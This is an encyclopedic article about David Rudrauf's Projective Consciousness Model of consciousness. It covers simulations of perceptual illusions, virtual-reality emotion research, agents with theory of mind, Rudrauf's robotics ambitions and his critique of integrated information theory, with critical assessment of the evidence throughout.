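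If the first two probabilities were swapped, the agent would buy the cake. The choice depends on preferences that the modeller supplies, so a researcher would have to measure a real customer's preferences before predicting what that customer will do. Otherwise, the researcher could explain almost any choice afterwards by finding preferences that fit it.

### What the simulations showed

One of the 2017 simulations concerned the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. When the simulated viewpoint was far away, the drawing contained almost no perspective information, so neither orientation had lower free energy and the system could switch between them. From close up, the nearer face was noticeably larger, so one orientation had lower free energy and perception could settle on it. The model also offers an explanation of virtual-reality illusions in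 which people seem to see their own body from outside. In the model, conflicting signals make a third-person perspective, which we normally use only in imagination, the best explanation of the sensory input.

The role of imagination is clearest in a simulation that Williford and colleagues describe in their 2018 article. An agent starts in a safe but dull room. Beyond it is a room with a frightening pit, and beyond that a safe and pleasant room. An agent with a strong imagination hesitates, crosses the pit and reaches the pleasant room, because imagining the goal lowers its free energy near the pit. An agent with a weaker imagination wanders near its starting point and never finds anything better. It is stuck in a local minimum, a situation better than those nearby but worse than one further off.

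According to the press release, the model can effectively predict a vast range of known human behaviours. But reproducing an illusion that psychologists have already described is easier than predicting something new. In the pit simulation, the team compared two programs with each other rather than with people. According to the 2018 article, experiments to test such predictions were still in preparation. The University also acknowledged that researchers would have to build each possible behaviour into the system, so "predict" seems too strong.

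Rudrauf claimed more specifically in the press release that the model behaves like a person with autism when deprived of imagination. The agent with the weaker imagination does move about repetitively and avoid new places, but so might an anxious or depressed person, or someone comfortable where they were. The simulation gives researchers a hypothesis to test. To support it, they would need to identify a pattern of behaviour that the model predicts for autistic people but not for these others, and then find that pattern in autistic people.

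### The Moon illusion

*The Moon Illusion explained by the Projective Consciousness Model* (Rudrauf, Bennequin and Williford, 2018), which came out in a journal in 2020, put the model to a better test. The Moon looks larger near the horizon than high in the sky, although it fills the same visual angle, about half a degree. Most people say that the horizon Moon looks closer, although a traditional explanation of the illusion is that the brain takes it to be further away and enlarges it to compensate.

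Rudrauf and colleagues propose that the brain chooses the projective frame that makes best use of the available information. Near the horizon, trees and buildings concentrate the information in a narrow region, so the frame narrows and the Moon takes up more of it. When the Moon is high in an empty sky, the frame widens and the Moon takes up less of it. As a rough illustration, if the brain treats every frame as 45° wide, a half-degree Moon will look 0.63° wide in a frame that really covers 36°, and 0.38° wide in one that covers 60°. People then infer the Moon's distance from its apparent size, so a larger Moon usually seems closer, which resolves the paradox.

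Simulations produced the illusion at a range of strengths. The team also tested six people in virtual reality, who adjusted a moon near the horizon until it looked as large as another between 10° and 70° up. With mountains and buildings in the scene, the higher moons looked smaller on average. When the researchers removed the landscape, this effect disappeared, as they had predicted. (The virtual moons were almost 3° wide, more than five times as wide as the real one.)

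The model's curves fitted the results better than a straight line did. This is modest evidence, because the team adjusted two parameters to fit each participant, and a straight line is a weak alternative. It would be fairer to set the parameters in advance from the scenery, or to compare the model with a rival theory of the illusion. The model also predicts, more unusually, that some moons should look slightly oval. Four of the five people who completed that task sometimes saw moons at the side as oval. If larger studies confirm this, it will count against an older geometrical theory by the philosopher Patrick Heelan, in which the Moon always looks round. But one version of the PCM also predicts a round Moon, so round moons would not refute the PCM.

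### A model without a brain mechanism

The PCM specifies what a conscious system computes, but Rudrauf and his colleagues did not implement a neural process that performs the computation. A reader could object that the model leaves out how the brain produces consciousness, which is what Rudrauf wanted to know when he joined Varela. The Moon paper suggests a connection with grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Their firing patterns stretch when the surroundings change, and the team hypothesized that this reflects a change of projective frame, but had no recordings to test the idea.

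They reply that scientists can model experience before they know its basis in the brain. Williford and colleagues present the PCM as independent of any particular brain implementation. In *De la psychologie phénoménologique à la cybernétique* (2019), Rudrauf argued that purely psychological models are important for forming well-founded hypotheses about the brain. This is one side of Varela's mutual constraints, in which researchers use a description of experience to work out what to look for in the brain.

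It is reasonable to model experience and behaviour before neurons, just as Mendel found rules of inheritance long before anyone knew what DNA did. In a 2014 study, Messé, Rudrauf and colleagues also found that adding biological detail does not necessarily improve a model's predictions, but they learned this by comparing all eight of their models with brain scans. Until the PCM makes definite predictions about neurons, brain recordings cannot be evidence against it or favour it over another model that produces the same experience and behaviour by different means.

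### Studying fear in virtual reality

In Geneva, Rudrauf directed the Laboratory of Multimodal Modelling of Emotion and Feeling. Its name and methods both reflected Damasio's distinction between emotion and feeling. According to the lab, researchers used virtual heights to make people intensely afraid, recorded their bodily responses and asked them what they felt. Heights are useful for this because a drop can frighten people even when they know they are standing on a solid floor.

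The experiments drew on appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how a person evaluates an event, for example as dangerous or beyond their control. The laboratory's researchers wanted to know what causes an emotion, how it develops over time, and whether its parts change together. If someone's heart races well before they report fear, or they report fear without any bodily change, the responses called "fear" may be only loosely linked. They also wrote software for building sequences of virtual rooms, triggering events in them and collecting participants' reports.

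The laboratory also worked with the Geneva police to study how virtual reality and training in emotion regulation might prepare officers for situations in the field. It contributed to VRelief, a virtual-reality hypnosis tool for children undergoing painful emergency procedures, which won a prize at a Geneva hospital hackathon in March 2019.

Virtual reality also let researchers put people and simulated agents in the same situation. A person can walk up to a virtual pit much like the one in the 2018 simulation, and researchers can compare their hesitation, route and reported fear with the agent's. The Swiss Center for Affective Sciences' *Activity Report January 2019* lists a doctoral project under Rudrauf's supervision that used PCM agents to predict people's emotions and whether they would approach or avoid something. Unlike the pit scenario, the project also took into account that people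 consider how a situation looks to somebody else.

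## Artificial agents and the move to Paris-Saclay

Rudrauf also hoped to build machines that run on the PCM, and he explained why to two Swiss newspapers. Eckert (2018) interviewed him for *Le Matin Dimanche* under a headline that quotes him, *J'aimerais contribuer à créer de nouvelles espèces d'êtres artificiels* ("I would like to help create new species of artificial beings").

In the interview, Rudrauf described a childhood dream of machines that would behave like us, but without "a real consciousness". They would have their own memories and form emotional bonds with people. He imagined them as a new species, free and autonomous, that might one day carry something of humanity beyond humanity.

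The small robots in his laboratory ran a very simplified version of the model. When one turned its attention away from the group, some of the others turned to look at the same thing. Eckert asked whether the model would let a computer predict what a particular person will do. Rudrauf said no, because the computer would need that person's entire memory and the memories of everyone they deal with. He thought building a new individual from scratch was much more feasible.

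By April 2019, Rudrauf's main interest was building an artificial consciousness, he told Floret (2019) in *Pourquoi veut-on rendre les robots empathiques?*. He said a real one would involve empathy, and called the "empathic" robots of the time essentially empty shells, to which people attribute more than they contain. He had started a company, Scaphe, with Jennah Kriebel to develop robots governed by an artificial consciousness, partly because public funders tend to avoid risky interdisciplinary projects.

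Rudrauf also warned that if truly conscious machines emerge, people and machines will need protection from each other equally, and the law will have to consider the machines' interests. He saw a dilemma for companies, which would be designing products they could not own if exploiting a conscious being is slavery. He said one conclusion of a public ethics event he had helped to organise was that, for now, people should perhaps fear AI itself less than the large companies that use it to manipulate them on social networks.

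Floret also interviewed the lawyer Nicolas Capt, who warned that a robot could make a lonely person emotionally dependent on it and collect their secrets, even if the robot is not conscious and only imitates empathy.

### Agents with a point of view

*Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that choose what to do by imagining how things would look from different positions. The programmers give each agent a preference between 0 and 1 for every object and every other agent. A preference of 0.5 is neutral, and anything above that means the agent "likes" the object or other agent.

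How much a preference matters depends on how large the thing appears. Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues (2021), in *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans for immersive psychological research*, give the formula for a closely related version of the program. Leaving out a factor for attention, it is

μ = wp + (1 − w) × 0.5, where w = (v/V)^(1/4)

Here μ is the perceived value of an object, p the agent's preference for it, v its apparent volume, and V the volume of the whole field of consciousness. Suppose an agent likes a cube at 0.9. If the cube fills one ten-thousandth of the field, w is 0.1 and the perceived value is 0.54, which is almost neutral. If the agent moves closer and the cube fills one sixteenth of the field, w is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.70. For a cube it dislikes at 0.1, the same approach lowers the value from 0.46 to 0.30. The agent therefore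 perceives higher value when it approaches what it likes and keeps away from what it dislikes. It also tries to reduce its uncertainty, which is greater for objects far away or off to one side. Its free energy is lowest when value is high and uncertainty is low.

The team put two agents and two cubes on a flat floor and studied one of the agents, the "subject", in four situations. They ran each situation 100 times from different starting positions, with 70 moves per run.

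In one situation, much like the earlier pit scenario, a cube the subject disliked stood in front of one it liked. In the run the team illustrates, a subject that could imagine two moves ahead fled, while one that could imagine three went around the disliked cube and reached the other. The second subject's free energy rose on the way before falling.

In another simulation, the two agents preferred different cubes. A subject that adopted the other agent's preferences left its own favourite to join that agent, and ended up slightly worse off by its own measures. A subject that did not adopt them stayed where it was, which the team compared to the restricted interests of some autistic people.

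The team also simulated social anxiety. When the subject believed that the other agent disliked it, it took a detour to its favourite cube. When the programmers also made it imagine that the other agent was always facing it, it ran away.

The last situation adapts the Sally–Anne test, in which a child predicts where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. Both agents liked the same cube, but the subject wanted to avoid the other agent, so it kept its distance. The experimenters then swapped the two cubes, which looked identical. If the other agent saw the swap, the subject still stayed away. Otherwise, the subject went to the cube it liked, because it predicted the other agent would go to the wrong one.

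The team did not fit any of these simulations to human data. They wanted to show that one set of principles could generate several behaviours psychologists already know, and they argued that failure would have falsified the theory. That argument overstates the risk they took, because they tried several versions of the program before the one they published. In the anxiety simulation, they also supplied the beliefs that cause the avoidance. The false-belief result is more impressive, since the subject exploits the other agent's mistake without a rule for doing so.

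These results do not show that the agents need projective geometry, because the four situations varied the agents' imagination, preferences and beliefs but not their geometry. The team accepts that other algorithms could produce the same behaviour. The program was too slow to control robots live, so the team ran it first, then replayed the results on two Cozmo toy robots.

### Two coffee machines

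In the second 2021 paper, the agents became virtual humans whose faces could smile, frown, turn pale and sweat. Two of them started on opposite sides of a building at a petrol station, and each wanted coffee. They slightly preferred one of the two vending machines (0.60 against 0.55). They strongly disliked meeting each other, and neither could see where the other was going until they arrived.

The best choice depends on theory of mind, which comes in orders. An order-0 agent ignores what the other is thinking and goes to the better machine. An order-1 agent assumes the other is order 0 and will go to the better machine, so it goes to the ordinary one. An order-2 agent can predict that an order-1 agent will do this, so it takes the better machine.

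| Subject's order | Other agent's order | Subject goes to | Other agent goes to | Do they meet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | better machine | better machine | yes |
| 1 | 0 | ordinary machine | better machine | no |
| 1 | 1 | ordinary machine | ordinary machine | yes |
| 2 | 1 | better machine | ordinary machine | no |

The agents behaved as predicted in the table. An order-2 subject could also learn from a mistake. While the other agent was out of sight, the subject kept updating two predictions of where that agent was, one for each order it might have. If they met, the subject kept the order whose prediction was closer to the other agent's actual position. In one case, the subject wrongly assumed that the other agent was order 0 and met it at the ordinary machine. On the next trial, the subject went to the better machine and had it to itself.

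The team wants to use such agents to assess people's theory of mind in virtual reality. They call their virtual humans "a good sampler" of how real people would behave in this task, but did not compare them with real people. A person who walks to the ordinary machine may have thought about the other customer, or may just prefer that machine's coffee. The simulated agents had identical preferences, and each attributed the right ones to the other, so once a subject had the right order, its predictions were perfect. With a human participant, the program would have to infer the person's preferences and reasoning at the same time.

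A later version begins to do this. *The Projective Consciousness Model* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2023) describes a subject that goes to the ordinary machine to avoid another agent, unaware that the other agent likes it and has predicted its choice. After they meet, the subject revises the preference and the order it attributes to the other agent, and on the next trial it takes the better machine.

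The 2023 review also adds facial expression to the actions an agent can choose. In a preliminary simulation, an agent smiles at another agent it dislikes, because it takes into account how a frown would affect the other. It cannot control its pallor, sweating or wide pupils. The other agent comes closer if it responds only to the smile, but moves away if it is sensitive to the involuntary signs. The team again had no human data for comparison.

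These simulations come from more than one program. In the review, Rudrauf and colleagues admit that no definitive implementation unites all the components of the PCM, and that they sometimes used "ad hoc solutions" to make a particular simulation work. For example, the robot agents lack the part of the model that explains the Moon illusion, so the illusion would not arise in them. Success in one simulation is therefore weaker evidence for the others than if the same program had produced them all.

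### Are the agents conscious?

An agent can run on a model of consciousness without being conscious. In the robot paper, Rudrauf and colleagues write that they are "not at all claiming" that PCM agents are conscious. They think science has not established which physical or computational conditions produce experience, and may never do so. They are more willing to claim that their agents' behaviour follows principles that govern consciousness. Even this claim assumes that the PCM is right about human consciousness, which the simulations cannot establish.

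They were also sceptical about the AI of 2021, when they were writing. They wrote that deep-learning systems could beat people at games such as Go, but that most AI systems performed computations closer to the brain's unconscious processing. Conversely, they thought a conscious system might have very limited intelligence. They did not discuss language models.

Rudrauf has been more openly critical of integrated information theory, which Giulio Tononi developed. The theory identifies consciousness with information that a system has as a whole but its parts do not have separately, measured by a quantity called Φ. Rudrauf published a critique of it in 2022 with the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker and with Williford. In papers with other colleagues, he makes two of the main objections. The first is that the theory attributes consciousness to power grids, metabolic networks and even a pair of suitably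 connected photodiodes. The second is that it tries to explain the subjective perspective using only information theory, and so fails to capture what having a point of view is like.

Tononi and other defenders accept that some very simple systems could have a minimal kind of consciousness, so they do not regard the photodiodes as a refutation. Intuitions about photodiodes are weak evidence, because we have no independent way to check them. The PCM tries to meet the more specific objection about perspective. But it avoids implausible verdicts about machines partly because it does not specify what else an agent with a projective field would need to be conscious, and so cannot be used to judge whether a given machine is conscious.

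### Paris-Saclay

Rudrauf became a professor in Geneva in 2016, according to the career summary that Eckert printed. His 2021 papers still list Geneva as his affiliation, but the 2023 review lists Université Paris-Saclay. The Geneva archive's record of the review lists funding from the Agence Nationale de la Recherche, the French research funding agency, under grant ANR-22-CPJ2-0135-01. The grant number indicates a 2022 grant for a *chaire de professeur junior*, a fixed-term post that can lead to a permanent professorship.

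His Université Paris-Saclay faculty page, *Rudrauf David*, still listed him as "Professeur (CPJ)" in April 2026. He works in the faculty of sport sciences, which suits his interest in how people imagine and plan movement. Older pages, such as the University of Geneva's list of his media appearances, still place his laboratory in Geneva.

He continues to develop the PCM. Université Paris-Saclay describes his group's work on artificial agents in virtual reality, tests of people's ability to navigate ambiguous situations and understand others, and social robots. In the 2023 review, he and his colleagues proposed "Perspective Neural Networks", which would build geometrical frames into the layers of a neural network. They hoped this would help a system transfer what it learns from one sense to another, such as from vision to touch, and make its internal representations easier for people to understand.

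### Does geometry make an agent curious?

The robot simulations had not compared projective geometry with any alternative. *Action of the Euclidean versus projective group on an agent's internal space* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Ruet and colleagues, 2025), with Rudrauf as last author, compared it with Euclidean geometry.

Their agent looks for a single object. It has the direction to face but not the object's exact position, so it spreads its belief over a range of positions in its internal space. For each possible move, it calculates the epistemic value, which is the information it expects to gain about the object's position from its next observation. It makes the move with the highest value, observes the object through a noisy sensor, updates its belief using Bayes' rule, and repeats the process. It plans only one move ahead and has no reward apart from curiosity.

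In the projective case, an object straight ahead at distance z appears in the internal space at

z′ = z/(γz + 1)

where γ sets the strength of the distortion. When γ is 0, the space is Euclidean and z′ equals z. When γ is 1, objects at distances 1, 2 and 10 appear at 0.50, 0.67 and 0.91, so the space squeezes distant positions together.

The sensor's error has a fixed size in the internal space. If that error is 0.01 and γ is 1, the error in the real world is about 0.09 for an object at distance 2 and about 0.04 at distance 1. The agent can locate the object more precisely from close up, so it approaches. In the Euclidean case, the error is 0.01 at every distance, so the agent learns nothing extra by moving.

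Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues proved this result for sufficiently small sensor errors and a finite set of moves, and then simulated it. At each of 20 steps, the agent could move in one of eight directions or stay where it was. The projective agent always approached the object. The Euclidean agent never moved, because all its options had the same value and the researchers had programmed it to stay still in a tie.

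They also simulated an agent with a narrow field of view and two objects to find. Each time it observed one, the value of moving closer to that object fell, while its uncertainty about the unseen object stayed the same. How it explored depended on the strength of the distortion and the noise in its sensor.

The team concludes that these results further support the PCM. The results do show that an agent's internal geometry can change its behaviour even when its goal stays the same. But much of the difference comes from holding the sensor's error constant in the internal space, which gives the Euclidean agent a sensor that works equally well at any distance. People judge depth less precisely when things are far away. A Euclidean agent with that limitation would also learn more by moving closer, so it would approach the object too. A fairer test would give both agents the same sensor in the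 real world and compare their paths with those of people doing the same search.
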